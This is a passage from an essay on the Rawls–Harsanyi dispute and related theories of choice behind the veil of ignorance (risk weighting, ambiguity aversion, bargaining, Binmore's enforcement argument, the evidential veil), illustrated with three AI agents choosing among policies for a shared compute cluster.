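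Rawls replied in 1974 that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for a society's basic institutions rather than a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi answered that the examples can be made larger. A government may have to decide whether hundreds of thousands of patients who could recover should have priority over hundreds of thousands who could not. He asked at what number of people the basic principles of morality would change.

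A better reply concerns who counts as least advantaged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Rawls had in mind people who take part in the economy, such as unskilled workers on the lowest incomes. He left support for people who are permanently unable to work to be covered by separate principles of assistance, which he didn't specify. The difference principle therefore doesn't apply to some of Harsanyi's examples, but this also means that we can't use it to decide what to do in those cases.

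Saving for future generations presents a similar problem. If technological progress will make our descendants richer, the difference principle seems to forbid us to save for them, because that would transfer resources from a poorer generation to a richer one. Harsanyi complains that Rawls avoids this result only by making the parties, who are otherwise self-interested, care about their descendants. He admits that standard utilitarian calculations can require too much saving, more than half of national income, but he thinks more realistic estimates of how much future people would benefit can solve this problem.

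### Is any risk of disaster worth taking?

The Chicago example depends on continuity, the last of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. Continuity implies that some sufficiently small chance of disaster is worth accepting to get an excellent outcome instead of an adequate one. The maximin rule rejects every such gamble.

Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, argues that this condition is central to the dispute. He thinks a follower of Rawls would most naturally answer Harsanyi by rejecting it, on the grounds that losing one's basic liberties is so bad that no increase in income could justify even a tiny increase in the risk of losing them. Daskal thinks this reply might support part of Rawls's principle of equal liberties, but not the difference principle.

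Suppose that, in the cluster, any utility below 3 is a disaster and the chooser has an equal chance of being each agent. It first minimises the chance of disaster, then maximises expected utility. It rejects P, which leaves one agent in three below 3. Q and R leave no agent below 3, so it chooses Q, which has the higher average. To make it choose R, we would have to set the disaster threshold above 4 but no higher than 5, and explain why 4 is disastrous while 5 is acceptable.

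Minimising the chance of disaster can also conflict with protecting the worst off. If utilities below 3 count as disastrous, the chooser would prefer (12, 9, 1) to (4, 2, 2), because the first list has one disastrous place and the second has two. Under maximin, the chooser would prefer the second list, because its lowest utility is 2 rather than 1.

If one outcome is so bad that nothing can compensate for the risk of it, Rawls does not need to claim that gains above the minimum matter little. Daskal therefore suspects that Rawls conflated two arguments. One rejects continuity, and the other is an ordinary expected-utility argument that the possible gains are too small to justify the possible losses.

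Philosophers disagree about whether such sharp breaks in value exist. Dale Dorsey argues that fulfilling a long-term project, such as becoming a philosopher, is worth more than relieving any number of mild headaches. Daskal replies that it makes sense to accept a small enough risk to the project to get rid of a headache, and that people who take painkillers appear to agree. I find this convincing for headaches, but people rarely face such an explicit gamble with their basic liberties, so it is less clear what their behaviour shows about Rawls's strongest example.

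### Would self-interested parties choose the difference principle?

Even if the parties can't estimate their chances of being each person, they may still have reason to reject the difference principle. *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Gustafsson, 2018) argues for this with a choice between two basic structures. Under one, a fair lottery gives either Alice or Bob a well-being of 5 and the other 1. Under the other, each gets 2 for certain.

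Gustafsson starts with a version of the difference principle that ranks options by the expected value of what the worst-off person gets in each final outcome. The chance process always leaves someone with 1, so this version ranks the certain 2 above it. But Alice and Bob would each expect 3 from the chance process. A party behind the veil can see this without knowing or estimating its chance of being Alice. Whoever it turns out to be, it would expect to do better under a principle that ranked the chance process higher.

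Gustafsson rejects the possible reply that Rawls's parties should ignore all probabilities. He says Rawls excluded only those derived from the principle of insufficient reason, because they would let the parties guess at what the veil is supposed to hide. Risks that people will face in society have an objective basis, and a principle of justice has to deal with them. A defender of Rawls also cannot easily appeal to caution, because Rawls denied that his argument depends on the parties being risk-averse. Gustafsson says his own argument requires only that they are not extremely risk-averse.

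Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argue the other way. An egalitarian who knew how the chance process would turn out would prefer 2 each, whether the result was going to be (5, 1) or (1, 5). It seems odd to choose the chance process now if one would regret it whatever happened. Gustafsson replies that Rawls's parties are self-interested, not egalitarian, and that the principle of justice is supposed to follow from their self-interest. Someone can accept this reply and still value equality of outcomes on other grounds, but can't derive that value from self-interested choice behind the veil.

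According to Gustafsson, Rawls favoured a different version of the difference principle, which compares people's expectations before anyone knows how the risks will turn out. In the example, this version chooses the chance process because 3 is more than 2, so rejecting it requires a different argument. It has a drawback for anyone who cares about the final distribution, because it prefers the earlier coin toss for 11 to the safe policy of 5 each.

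### Two moral ideals

In *The Rawls–Harsanyi Dispute*, Moehler (2018) rejects the common view that Rawls and Harsanyi mainly disagree about decision theory. He argues that they model different moral ideals, and that neither wins the dispute. The difference between their veils supports this reading. Harsanyi treats people impartially by giving everyone's existing preferences the same weight, while Rawls asks what free and equal citizens could accept before they know what they want. Harsanyi allows that the equal chance of being anyone can express a moral principle of giving everyone's interests equal weight. In that case, equal weighting is an assumption built into the veil, so the veil doesn't prove that the weights should be equal.

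Moehler's view doesn't answer every objection to Rawls. Gustafsson, for example, accepts Rawls's veil and his self-interested parties but argues that they would not choose the principle Rawls expected. Even if Rawls's argument fails, Harsanyi's conclusion doesn't automatically follow. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* finds the argument for maximin unconvincing, but adds that simple addition is only one of many functions that morality might tell us to maximise. A designer who wants to use the veil to choose between P and R therefore has to decide, and justify, what the chooser knows, how it compares the agents' utilities and how it treats risk.

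## Other attitudes to risk and ignorance behind the veil

Many attitudes to risk lie between Harsanyi's neutrality and maximin, which ranks options only by their worst case, and each can lead to a different principle. On the shared cluster, a moderately cautious chooser picks the compromise Q, which ranks first under neither average utility nor maximin.

### Giving more weight to the worse places

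Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, adopts Harsanyi's framework, including the equal chance of being each person, but replaces expected utility with a theory called risk-weighted expected utility. To apply it, we list the possible utilities from the worst, u₁, to the best, uₙ. The chooser is sure of getting at least u₁. Each step up from there counts only in proportion to a function r of the probability pᵢ of getting uᵢ or more:

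u₁ + Σ r(pᵢ)(uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁), summed from i = 2 to n

The function r rises from 0 to 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the chooser is cautious, because a 2/3 chance of an improvement counts as only 4/9.

Policy P guarantees 1, with a 2/3 chance of at least 9 and a 1/3 chance of 12. With r(p) = p², it is worth 1 + 4/9 × 8 + 1/9 × 3 = 4.89. Q is worth 4 + 4/9 × 4 = 5.78 and R is worth 5, so the chooser picks Q. We get the same numbers by giving the worst-off agent a weight of 5/9, the next 3/9 and the best-off 1/9. Buchak calls this kind of view relative prioritarianism. On this view, everyone's interests count, but those of the relatively worse off count for more.

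| r(p) | P | Q | R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 7.33 | 6.67 | 5 | P |
| p² | 4.89 | 5.78 | 5 | Q |
| p⁴ | 2.62 | 4.79 | 5 | R |

If r is a power of p, the choice changes from P to Q at an exponent of about 1.35 and from Q to R at about 3.42.

The theory allows for a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Some people value a 0.1 increase in the chance of a prize more when it makes the prize certain than when it leaves some doubt. Expected utility theory rules this out, but with r(p) = p², raising the chance from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.19 of the prize's value, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.17.

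Many functions r are compatible with the theory, so Buchak chooses among them by considering how we should take risks for other people. She thinks that if you had to choose between two medical treatments for a stranger whose attitude to risk you didn't know, you should normally choose the safer one. She concludes that the chooser behind the veil should have the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk. If that attitude has an exponent of 3, the chooser picks Q, and if it has an exponent of 4, the chooser picks R.

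### When the results are uncertain too

The policies in the table have known results. If a policy's results are uncertain, the chooser faces one risk about what will happen and another about who it will be. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that Buchak's approach goes wrong when both risks are present. His examples involve two people, Cat and Dan, and two equally likely events. Both people are cautious, with r(p) = p², so they give the worse of two equally likely outcomes a weight of 3/4 and the better one 1/4.

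| Option | Event 1 (Cat, Dan) | Event 2 (Cat, Dan) | Rank-weighted value of each event | Value to Cat, to Dan | Value behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 32, 32 | 38, 26 | 30 |
| L | 32, 28 | 60, 32 | 29, 39 | 39, 29 | 32 |
| M | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 26, 38 | 32, 32 | 30 |
| N | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31, 31 | 31, 31 | 31 |

We could first value the distribution in each event and then apply the risk weights to the two events. This gives K a value of 32 and L 31.5, so we would choose K even though Cat and Dan both prefer L. Or we could first value the gamble that each person faces and then weight the two people. This gives M a value of 32 and L 31.5, so we would choose M even though L leads to a better distribution whichever event occurs.

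Nebel sees no reason for a chooser behind the veil to evaluate either risk before the other. The chooser would instead consider four equally likely possibilities: being Cat in event 1, Dan in event 1, Cat in event 2 or Dan in event 2. As the last column shows, the chooser now ranks L above both K and M, but it also ranks N above them. The veil therefore leads to both kinds of mistake, since K has a better distribution than N in both events, and Cat and Dan both prefer M to N.

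The underlying problem is that rank weights let people who have nothing at stake affect a choice. Suppose two people can get either 32 each or 16 and 64, while two others get 32 each either way. With r(p) = p², the equal split scores 32 and the unequal split 27. If the two others get 80 each instead, the unequal split scores higher, 47 to 44, because the person with 64 is no longer the best off and so has a larger weight.

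Now suppose a coin flip determines whether the two others get 32 or 80. One plan uses the equal split when they get 32 and the unequal split when they get 80, while another does the reverse. Under the rank-weighted rule, the first plan produces a better distribution however the coin lands. But each person has the same chances of the same utilities under both plans, so a chooser who might be any of them is indifferent. Nebel shows that this conflict arises for every set of unequal rank weights.

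This is awkward for Buchak because she uses the veil to find choices we can justify to each person, and it is hard to justify N to people who all prefer M. Nebel doesn't claim to have refuted rank-weighted rules themselves. Someone could defend them without the veil by arguing directly that the worse off should have priority.

Whether we evaluate the risks separately or together can also change the choice on the cluster. Suppose, as in an earlier variation, that C is equally likely to get 8 or 0 under Q, while A and B get 8 for certain. With r(p) = p², Q is worth 4.67 if we evaluate the two risks separately, in either order, so R wins with 5. If we treat the six combinations of agent and event as equally likely possibilities, Q is worth 5.56 and wins.

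### Unknown chances

Harsanyi and Buchak assume the chooser knows its exact chance of being each person. Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, assumes only that the chooser has some beliefs about what those chances might be. He illustrates the difference with two coins. You know one is fair. The other has either two heads or two tails, and you have no idea which. You might think heads is 50% likely with either coin and still pay more for a bet on the fair one. This preference for known chances is called ambiguity aversion.

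Stefánsson argues that ambiguity aversion is a form of risk aversion. The chance of winning is 0.5 with the fair coin, but either 0 or 1 with the other coin. Someone who prefers the fair coin dislikes a spread in the chances, just as a risk-averse investor dislikes a spread in returns. So if we accept Buchak's principle of caution and ambiguity aversion is reasonable, the chooser behind the veil should be ambiguity-averse too.

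To represent this attitude, Stefánsson lets utility depend on chances as well as outcomes. The value of a distribution D becomes Σ αᵢu(i, D), where αᵢ is the chance of belonging to group i and u(i, D) is the utility of belonging to that group given the whole distribution D. In his example, belonging to a well-off group has a utility of 9 and belonging to a less fortunate group has a utility of 4 if we ignore how others fare. If each group contains half the population, a utilitarian values the society at 6.5. Under Stefánsson's formula, the inequality can lower the two utilities to 3 and 2, which gives the society a value of 2.5.

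The formula reduces to average utility if the chooser accepts what Stefánsson calls chance neutrality, the view that chances don't matter once we know the outcome. On this view, if a patient dies because the only available kidney went to someone else, it makes no difference whether he had an equal chance of getting it. Stefánsson proves that, in his decision theory, a chooser who accepts chance neutrality must be indifferent to ambiguity. An ambiguity-averse chooser therefore can't accept utilitarianism or the standard form of prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people with low welfare, however well off everyone else is.

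The resulting principle lets the value of someone's welfare depend on how many people are better off, on how large the gaps are, or on both, whereas Buchak's ties a person's weight to their rank. This flexibility leaves the choice between P, Q and R open. Suppose we reduce every agent's utility by λ times the gap between the best-off and worst-off agents. The average is then 7.33 − 11λ for P, 6.67 − 4λ for Q and 5 for R. P has the highest average if λ is below 2/21, Q if it is between 2/21 and 5/12, and R if it is above 5/12.

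Stefánsson also claims that ambiguity aversion behind the veil implies aversion to inequality in society, but his coin example seems to imply the opposite. Suppose that in one society half the people have excellent lives and half have lives barely worth living. In another, either everyone has an excellent life or everyone has one barely worth living, and the chooser considers these equally likely. The chooser's chance of an excellent life is 0.5 in the first society and either 0 or 1 in the second, as with the two coins. An ambiguity-averse chooser would prefer the first society, even though it is certain to be unequal and the second is certain to be equal. A preference for equality would have to come from the chooser's more general aversion to risk, which Stefánsson also assumes.

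### The ignorant observer

In *The ignorant observer*, Gajdos and Kandil (2008) represent complete ignorance about who the observer will be by the set of all possible probabilities, from certainty of being A to certainty of being C, rather than assuming any particular beliefs. The observer keeps some part of this set and judges each policy by its lowest expected utility across that part. It maximises average utility if it keeps only the equal probabilities, and minimum utility if it keeps the whole set.

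Their most restrictive theorem adds two conditions: the agents' names don't matter, and mixing two equally good allocations brings no benefit if both have the same worst case. The observer must then maximise

k × minimum + (1 − k) × average

for some fixed k from 0 to 1. If k is 0.4, for example, the observer considers every set of probabilities that gives each of the three agents at least 0.2. The remaining 0.4 goes to whichever agent is worst off under the policy, so the observer acts as if it had a 0.6 chance of being that agent.

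With the utilities in the table, P beats Q when k is below 2/11, because its advantage of 2/3 in the average then outweighs its disadvantage of 3 in the minimum. Q beats R when 4k + 6.67(1 − k) is more than 5, so when k is below 5/8. The observer therefore picks P for k below 2/11, Q between 2/11 and 5/8, and R above 5/8.

These thresholds assume that the utilities share a common scale. Gajdos and Kandil's theorem instead gives every agent's utilities an equal range, as relative utilitarianism does. If the range covers only P, Q and R, P wins when k is below 1/19, Q wins when k is higher, and R never wins. If the range also covers leaving the cluster idle, Q wins for every k, so with this scaling the observer's attitude to ignorance doesn't affect the result.

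The ranges are equal because Gajdos and Kandil assume that, from behind the veil, every individual could reach the same highest and lowest levels of well-being. To the objection that a disabled person might have less opportunity for well-being than someone otherwise identical, they reply that the set of possible alternatives can include one without the disability. They describe the assumption in one place as having a strong ethical meaning and in another as strictly about knowledge. The ethical description seems more accurate, since the assumption determines how much each person's gains count.

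Gajdos and Kandil favour a value of k strictly between 0 and 1. If k is 1, the observer must consider complete ignorance no better than the certainty of being the worst-off person, which they find implausible. If k is 0, the observer must be indifferent between giving one person 1 and another 0, and giving each of them 1/2. This problem resembles the one Diamond raised against Harsanyi. If k is above 0, the observer prefers the equal division.

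But the mixed rule is indifferent to inequality among people who aren't the worst off. It ranks (1, 0, 0) and (1/2, 1/2, 0) equally, because they have the same average and the same minimum. Gajdos and Kandil acknowledge this weakness. Buchak's formula with r(p) = p² avoids it, since it gives 1/9 to the first list and 2/9 to the second.

### What the veil alone fixes

We can also ask which principles any self-interested chooser behind the veil could support, whatever its attitude to risk. Suppose a group doesn't know which of several states of the world will occur and has no probabilities for them. A chooser behind the veil then faces every combination of a state and a way of assigning people to places. A principle is supported from behind the veil if it always permits the same options as some rule that such a chooser could follow. The rule must depend only on the chooser's own utility, and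 not on how we label the states and options. It must also give the same answer if we replace every state with the same number of identical copies.

A theorem shows that a principle has this support exactly when it meets two conditions. First, the choice must not change if we swap people's utilities within a state, making the same swap for every option. Second, the choice must not change if we swap one person's utilities between states, again in the same way for every option. Both conditions are necessary because the swaps only relabel the possibilities that a chooser behind the veil faces. They are also sufficient because, for any principle that meets them, we can construct a chooser who supports it. This chooser imagines a society in which everyone always gets the same utility as the chooser, and picks whatever the principle would pick there.

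This excludes some attractive principles. Suppose two people each get either 10 or 0, depending on which of two states occurs:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed privilege | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |
| Alternating privilege | 10, 0 | 0, 10 |
| Shared fortune | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

From behind the veil, each option offers 10 in two of the four combinations of person and state, so a principle supported by the veil must permit all three options or none. If the states are equally likely, maximising the lowest individual expectation rules out fixed privilege, which leaves one person with no chance of 10. Maximising the expected utility of whoever ends up worst off permits only shared fortune. The theorem therefore excludes both principles, but it does not exclude averaging over everyone or maximin over all the combinations.

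We could restore the excluded principles by letting the chooser treat uncertainty about its identity differently from uncertainty about the world. The chooser would then need a reason to consider one before the other, which is the problem Nebel raised. If we instead let the chooser's rule depend on the labels of the states, every principle can be justified from behind the veil, and the test becomes useless.

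When the results are known, as they are for P, Q and R, there is only one state. The second condition then has no effect, and the first requires only that the agents' names don't matter. The sum, the minimum, Buchak's rank weights and Gajdos and Kandil's mixture all satisfy it. So does the Nash product, which a chooser follows if it maximises the average logarithm of its gains. Even a rule that picks the lowest sum satisfies it, because nothing so far requires the chooser to want more utility.

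The veil alone therefore guarantees little more than impartiality between the agents. We can exclude the perverse rule by assuming that the chooser prefers more utility to less, but P, Q and R all remain possible. To get a determinate answer, we also need a common scale for the agents' utilities and a specific attitude to risk or ignorance. If the results are uncertain, we also need to say how the chooser combines that uncertainty with its ignorance of who it is.

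### Does rationality settle the attitude to risk?

If rationality requires von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition for lotteries, then r(p) must equal p and Buchak's alternative fails. Nebel's examples count against using the veil together with risk weights, not against the weights alone. Expected utility combined with the unweighted sum avoids the conflicts he describes, but someone who finds the weights more convincing than the veil could give up the veil instead.

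Even independence doesn't determine how to choose when there are no probabilities. Gajdos and Kandil's observer maximises expected utility whenever it knows the probabilities, and is cautious only when it doesn't. They argue that Harsanyi's use of equal probabilities reflects a psychological attitude, neutrality towards uncertainty, that Rawls's approach assumes an extreme aversion to it, and that rationality requires neither attitude.

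Philosophers and economists also disagree about whether ambiguity aversion is rational. Stefánsson cites Gilboa and colleagues, who argue that it is sometimes more rational than indifference to ambiguity, and Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, who argue that it is generally irrational. Fleurbaey suggests that ambiguity aversion may be permissible in personal choices but not when we evaluate a society. Stefánsson points out that students, trade union leaders, actuaries and executives have all shown ambiguity aversion in experiments, which is evidence that the attitude is common but doesn't show that it is rational.

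Buchak's argument doesn't require rationality to single out one attitude to risk, because her principle of caution picks one. This is a moral principle about choosing for people whose attitudes we don't know, and it is harder to apply to the agents on the cluster. According to Stefánsson, Buchak thinks we should defer to a person's attitude to risk if we know it. If developers trained A, B and C to maximise expected reward, we know that all three are neutral about risks to their own totals. Deferring to that attitude would give r(p) = p and lead back to P, so a designer who wants the chooser to be more cautious than the agents needs some other reason for it.

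## Several choosers behind the veil: agreement, bargaining and enforcement

Harsanyi's impartial observer is a single person, but Rawls describes the original position as an agreement among several parties. If those parties have different attitudes to risk, they can disagree behind the veil much as they would without it. They then need a way to settle the disagreement, and what they agree to may depend on whether anyone will enforce the agreement.

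### Why one chooser might be enough

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argues that the veil removes everything the parties could disagree about. They don't know how they differ from one another, and they are equally rational and similarly placed, so any argument that convinces one convinces them all. We can therefore view the agreement "from the standpoint of one person selected at random". Rawls says the parties don't need a referee to pass proposals between them, forbid coalitions and announce when they have agreed. They also can't bargain, because none of them knows which principles would favour it and so which to hold out for.

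This argument requires the parties to have the same information, the same preferences and the same rule for choosing under uncertainty. The veil gives them the same information, and Rawls gives them the same preferences by assuming that everyone wants more primary goods. A common rule of choice is harder to secure. Rawls hides each party's own aversion to risk, but the parties still need some way to choose between a safe principle and a risky one. Ignorance can't provide that, so the theorist has to include it in the description of the parties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* (1996) observes that in a contract of this kind, the description of the parties alone determines what they agree to.

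Gaus and Thrasher (2015), in *Rational choice and the original position*, trace how Rawls changed that description. His early model was strategic, his middle one had parties behind the veil follow maximin, and his later work relied more on what is reasonable. Gaus and Thrasher also defend the view that a principle of justice is justified because specified choosers would rationally choose it under specified conditions. On this view, consent is never strictly a concern for Rawls or anyone else who uses the original position.

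Hampton (1980), in *Contracts and Choices*, had already argued that a contractual agreement on Rawls's principles does not occur in the original position, and ought not to. If one person's reasoning is enough, the other parties add nothing to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, presents the original position as a general agreement, not one person's judgment. The difference matters if someone might later want to back out, because only a party to an agreement would be breaking its word to others.

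Gerald Gaus argues that the parties reach a single answer only if we make them alike, which removes the differences in values that made a contract necessary. Parties who resemble real people would agree that several possible contracts are better than none, but would rank those contracts differently.

### Three choosers with different attitudes to risk

Suppose three choosers must pick a policy for the cluster before learning which of them will be A, B or C. They see the same table of utilities, accept the same scale and treat each position as equally likely, but they use different decision rules. One maximises expected utility, one uses Buchak's risk-weighted utility with r(p) = p², and one follows the maximin rule.

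| Chooser | P | Q | R | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 7.33 | 6.67 | 5 | P, Q, R |
| Risk-weighted utility | 4.89 | 5.78 | 5 | Q, R, P |
| Maximin | 1 | 4 | 5 | R, Q, P |

Each chooser wants a different policy, so we can't pick one chooser at random to represent the rest. In pairwise majority votes, Q beats both P and R by two to one. If the agents voted knowing their places, P would win with the votes of A and B, so the veil has changed the result without producing unanimity.

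The result also depends on who is behind the veil. P would win if a second expected-utility chooser replaced the risk-weighted one, and R would win if a second maximin chooser did. Rawls never had to say how many parties of each kind there are, because he assumed they were all of one kind.

### Who chooses the voting rule?

The three choosers haven't agreed to decide by majority. They could vote on whether to do so, but that vote would need a rule, and so would the choice of that rule. This regress could stop at several points.

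The outcome under a unanimity rule can depend on what happens if the choosers fail to agree, even though the rule seems neutral because it overrides nobody. If the cluster already runs P and will keep running it by default, the expected-utility chooser will veto any change. The risk-weighted chooser will do the same if the cluster runs Q, and the maximin chooser if it runs R. If the default is an idle cluster, all three choosers prefer every policy to the default, but unanimity doesn't help them choose among P, Q and R.

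Another idea is to accept a procedure if it would select itself when used to choose among procedures. Majority voting passes this test. If the choosers vote on procedures and know which policy each would produce, a procedure that leads to Q will win, and majority voting leads to Q. But letting the maximin chooser decide everything also passes, because that chooser would pick the procedure that leads to R.

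The choosers may also agree on a procedure while disagreeing about the policy. Suppose they can either vote by majority or draw lots to pick which of them decides. The draw gives P, Q and R a 1/3 chance each. The expected-utility chooser values it at 6.33, the risk-weighted chooser at 4.65 and the maximin chooser at 1. Majority voting would select Q, which they value at 6.67, 5.78 and 4 respectively, so all three prefer to vote. That ends the regress for these two procedures, but the choosers disagree again if someone proposes letting the expected-utility chooser decide.

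We could also use the veil again. *Original position arguments* explains that Rawls turns the question of whether a procedure is fair into one of rational choice behind the veil. The three choosers could therefore ask which procedure they would accept if they didn't know their own attitudes to risk. But they would have to weigh the chance of a policy they consider too risky against the chance of one they consider too cautious. That requires an attitude to risk, so a second veil raises the same problem.

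A designer can stop the regress with a moral argument, for example that majority voting gives each chooser an equal say. This is reasonable, but the rule is then justified by that argument and not by anyone's choice behind the veil.

### Bargaining over the policies

John Nash proposed a different way to settle disagreements in 1950. In his model, each bargainer has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, and everyone gets a fixed disagreement result if the talks fail. He required the outcome to meet four axioms:

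- Efficiency: no other feasible outcome is better for one bargainer and worse for none.
- Symmetry: if the bargainers' positions are identical, they gain equally.
- Scale invariance: changing the unit or zero of one bargainer's utilities doesn't change the outcome.
- Independence: removing options that the bargainers would not have chosen doesn't change the outcome.

Only the Nash product rule meets all four. To see why it picks Q, suppose that A, B and C know their places, get 0 if the talks fail and can agree on lotteries. Scale invariance lets us divide A's and B's utilities by 8 and C's by 4, which turns Q into (1, 1, 1). As we saw earlier, Q has the highest total of any policy on this scale. That total is 3, so no lottery over the policies can have a total above 3.

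In a larger problem, the agents could divide a total of 3 however they like. Their positions would be identical, so symmetry and efficiency would give each of them 1. The original problem has only some of these options, but (1, 1, 1) is among them, so independence makes it the outcome there too. On the original scale, this outcome is Q.

Critics have challenged each of these axioms. Thomas Schelling doubted symmetry in 1959, and John Thrasher has argued that it doesn't fit the traditional idea of a social contract. Without symmetry, bargainers can have unequal power, which we can represent by raising each one's gain to its own exponent before multiplying the gains together. If A and B each have an exponent of 1, the agents choose Q for certain as long as C's exponent is between about 0.83 and 3. Below that range they give P some chance of being chosen, and above it they give R some chance.

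Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced independence with a monotonicity axiom. Their solution compares each bargainer's gain with the most it could have gained. On the cluster, the smallest of these fractions is highest for a lottery with a 1/7 chance of P and a 6/7 chance of Q, under which A and C each expect 5/7 of their maximum. The egalitarian solution gives everyone the same gain, so it selects R. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this variety of solutions as a drawback of the whole approach, because the choice of axioms largely determines the outcome.

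The number of bargainers also matters. With two, Ariel Rubinstein's model, in which they take turns making offers, leads to Nash's result in certain cases. Rasmusen (2020) notes in *Back to Bargaining Basics* that Nash's axioms extend to any number of players, but that no step-by-step model of bargaining among many players has become standard. With three agents, A and B might make a deal without C, a possibility Nash's axioms don't cover.

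Rawls's main objection concerns the disagreement result. In an example from Richard Braithwaite, Matthew plays the trumpet and Luke plays the piano, and they can hear each other. Matthew would rather both play at once than neither play, while Luke would rather have silence. Matthew therefore has less to lose if they fail to agree, and Braithwaite's solution gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls adds that if Matthew were a jazz drummer who didn't care whether Luke played, he could play as often as he liked. Rawls concludes that a fair bargain needs a morally acceptable starting point, and he designed the original position to provide one.

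The three choosers behind the veil could also bargain, with the cluster left idle if they fail to agree. Multiplying their valuations gives about 36 for P, 154 for Q and 125 for R, so Q wins again. However, Nash's theorem assumes that every bargainer satisfies expected utility theory, and two of these three don't. Bargaining could also bring back an influence that Rawls wanted to exclude. In Rasmusen's model, bargaining harder makes the talks more likely to break down, so a more risk-averse player ends up with a smaller share.

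### Binmore's two answers

Even if the choosers all maximise expected utility, they must still keep the agreement once they learn their places. Binmore (1989), in *Social Contract I*, identifies this as one of three difficulties in Harsanyi's model, along with its assumption of symmetry and the source of its interpersonal comparisons. His own theory leads to a utilitarian rule if someone outside the group can enforce the agreement, and to an egalitarian rule if the agreement has to be self-enforcing.

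With enforcement, the argument follows Harsanyi's. If the parties have an equal chance of each place and a common scale of utility, they agree on P. They can accept the risk of becoming C because the enforcer will hold whoever becomes C to the agreement.

Without an enforcer, whoever turns out to be C gets 1 under P. It can object that the draw for places was only imaginary and ask for a new one, from which it would expect 7.33. Binmore lets anyone go back behind the veil like this at any time, so an arrangement lasts only if nobody gets less than they would expect from a new draw. That expectation is the average payoff, and if nobody gets less than the average, everyone must get the same. The parties therefore choose the best equal outcome, which is R. Q would not last because C gets 4 but would expect 6.67 from a new draw.

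This rule differs slightly from maximin. A policy that gave the agents 6, 6 and 5 would be at least as good as R for everyone, but the agent with 5 would expect 5.67 from a new draw. The difference disappears when the parties can transfer utility in small amounts, because they can then usually find an equal outcome that wastes no utility.

In this argument, the parties reach Harsanyi's conclusion only if they can commit to their agreement. Otherwise they reach one close to Rawls's, although Rawls himself assumed that the agreement binds them. The argument also suggests what happens under imperfect enforcement, where an agent can demand a new draw but loses something by doing so. Before subtracting that loss, C would gain 2.67 from a new draw under Q and 6.33 under P. If the loss is below 2.67, only R lasts. If it is between 2.67 and 6.33, Q lasts too, and if it is higher, so does P. Parties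 who want the highest average among the options that last therefore choose R, Q and P respectively in these three cases.

The weakest step is assuming a right to a new draw. Under P, A gets 12 and has no selfish reason to risk its place. C could refuse to cooperate until the others agree to a new draw, but if the cluster sat idle as a result, C would get 0 instead of 1. A and B have a reason to agree only if the agents already treat C's demand as legitimate, or if C can make A and B worse off for rejecting it without losing more itself.

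In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, Binmore (2006) attributes that legitimacy to evolution. When people deal with each other repeatedly, many efficient patterns of behaviour are equilibria, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Binmore claims that fairness norms evolved among our prehuman ancestors as a way to select one of these equilibria. He also uses their shared history to explain why people in the same society compare utilities in similar ways.

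If this account is correct, it explains why people might listen to C. The agents on the cluster have no such history, so their designer would have to build in both the norm and the common scale. The scale affects the egalitarian answer. If C's programmer doubled C's rewards, Q would give every agent 8 and replace R as the equal outcome.

### The evidential veil

Rawls admits that, in one case, the veil fails to stop self-interested parties from favouring themselves. They know that they all belong to the same generation and that whether earlier generations saved is already settled, so they could agree that nobody has to save for posterity. Rawls deals with this by changing the parties' motives.

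Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025), in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, instead change how the parties regard their own choice. On their view, the parties treat their agreement on a principle only as evidence that it governs society, not as a cause of its doing so. They also follow evidential decision theory, which tells them to choose the option they would most like to learn that they will choose. Since every generation is assumed to comply with the principles of justice, choosing a principle that requires saving is good news for the parties, because it is evidence that earlier generations saved for them.

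Treating the choice as evidence rather than as a cause solves another problem. If the choice of principle causes later people to exist, the parties can infer that they are the first generation, because they already exist. They would then do best to save nothing and leave no descendants. If their choice is only evidence, they can't infer this before choosing, and if they choose to save, they could still belong to a later, richer generation.

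However, the parties still have to decide how likely they are to be in each generation. In one of Gustafsson and Mogensen's cases, the first generation gets 5 if it doesn't save, and there is no second. If it saves, it gets 1, and there is a 50% chance that a second generation of the same size will exist and get 13. A party that maximises expected utility could value saving in three ways:

| Assumption about the party's place | Value of saving | Choice |
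|---|---|---|
| Each generation is equally likely | (1 + 13)/2 = 7 | Save |
| Each generation in each possible outcome is equally likely | (1 + 1 + 13)/3 = 5 | Indifferent |
| Each outcome keeps its own probability, with equal chances for the generations in it | 1/2 × 7 + 1/2 × 1 = 4 | Don't save |

Gustafsson and Mogensen favour the last assumption because, under the others, a party can follow a plan that is worse for everyone whatever happens. Suppose the first generation can choose between two gambles. The first gives it either 2 or 10, with no successors. The second gives it 11 whenever the first would have given it 10. Otherwise, the generation chooses again, between getting 3 with no successors and getting 7 with a second generation that gets 1.

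A party that considers each generation equally likely would choose the 7 and 1 at that later stage, because they average 4, which is more than 3. Anticipating this, it values the second gamble at 5 and the first at 6, so it takes the first. But it could have taken the second gamble and then chosen 3, which would have given the same people 3 or 11 instead of 2 or 10. Under the last assumption in the table, the party values the second gamble at 7.5 and avoids this mistake.

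The resulting principle maximises the expected average well-being of the people who exist. When the group is fixed and the results are known, it agrees with Harsanyi and picks P. Gustafsson and Mogensen reach it by assuming that every party maximises expected utility, so the evidential veil doesn't help choosers who disagree about risk.

### Agents who reason alike

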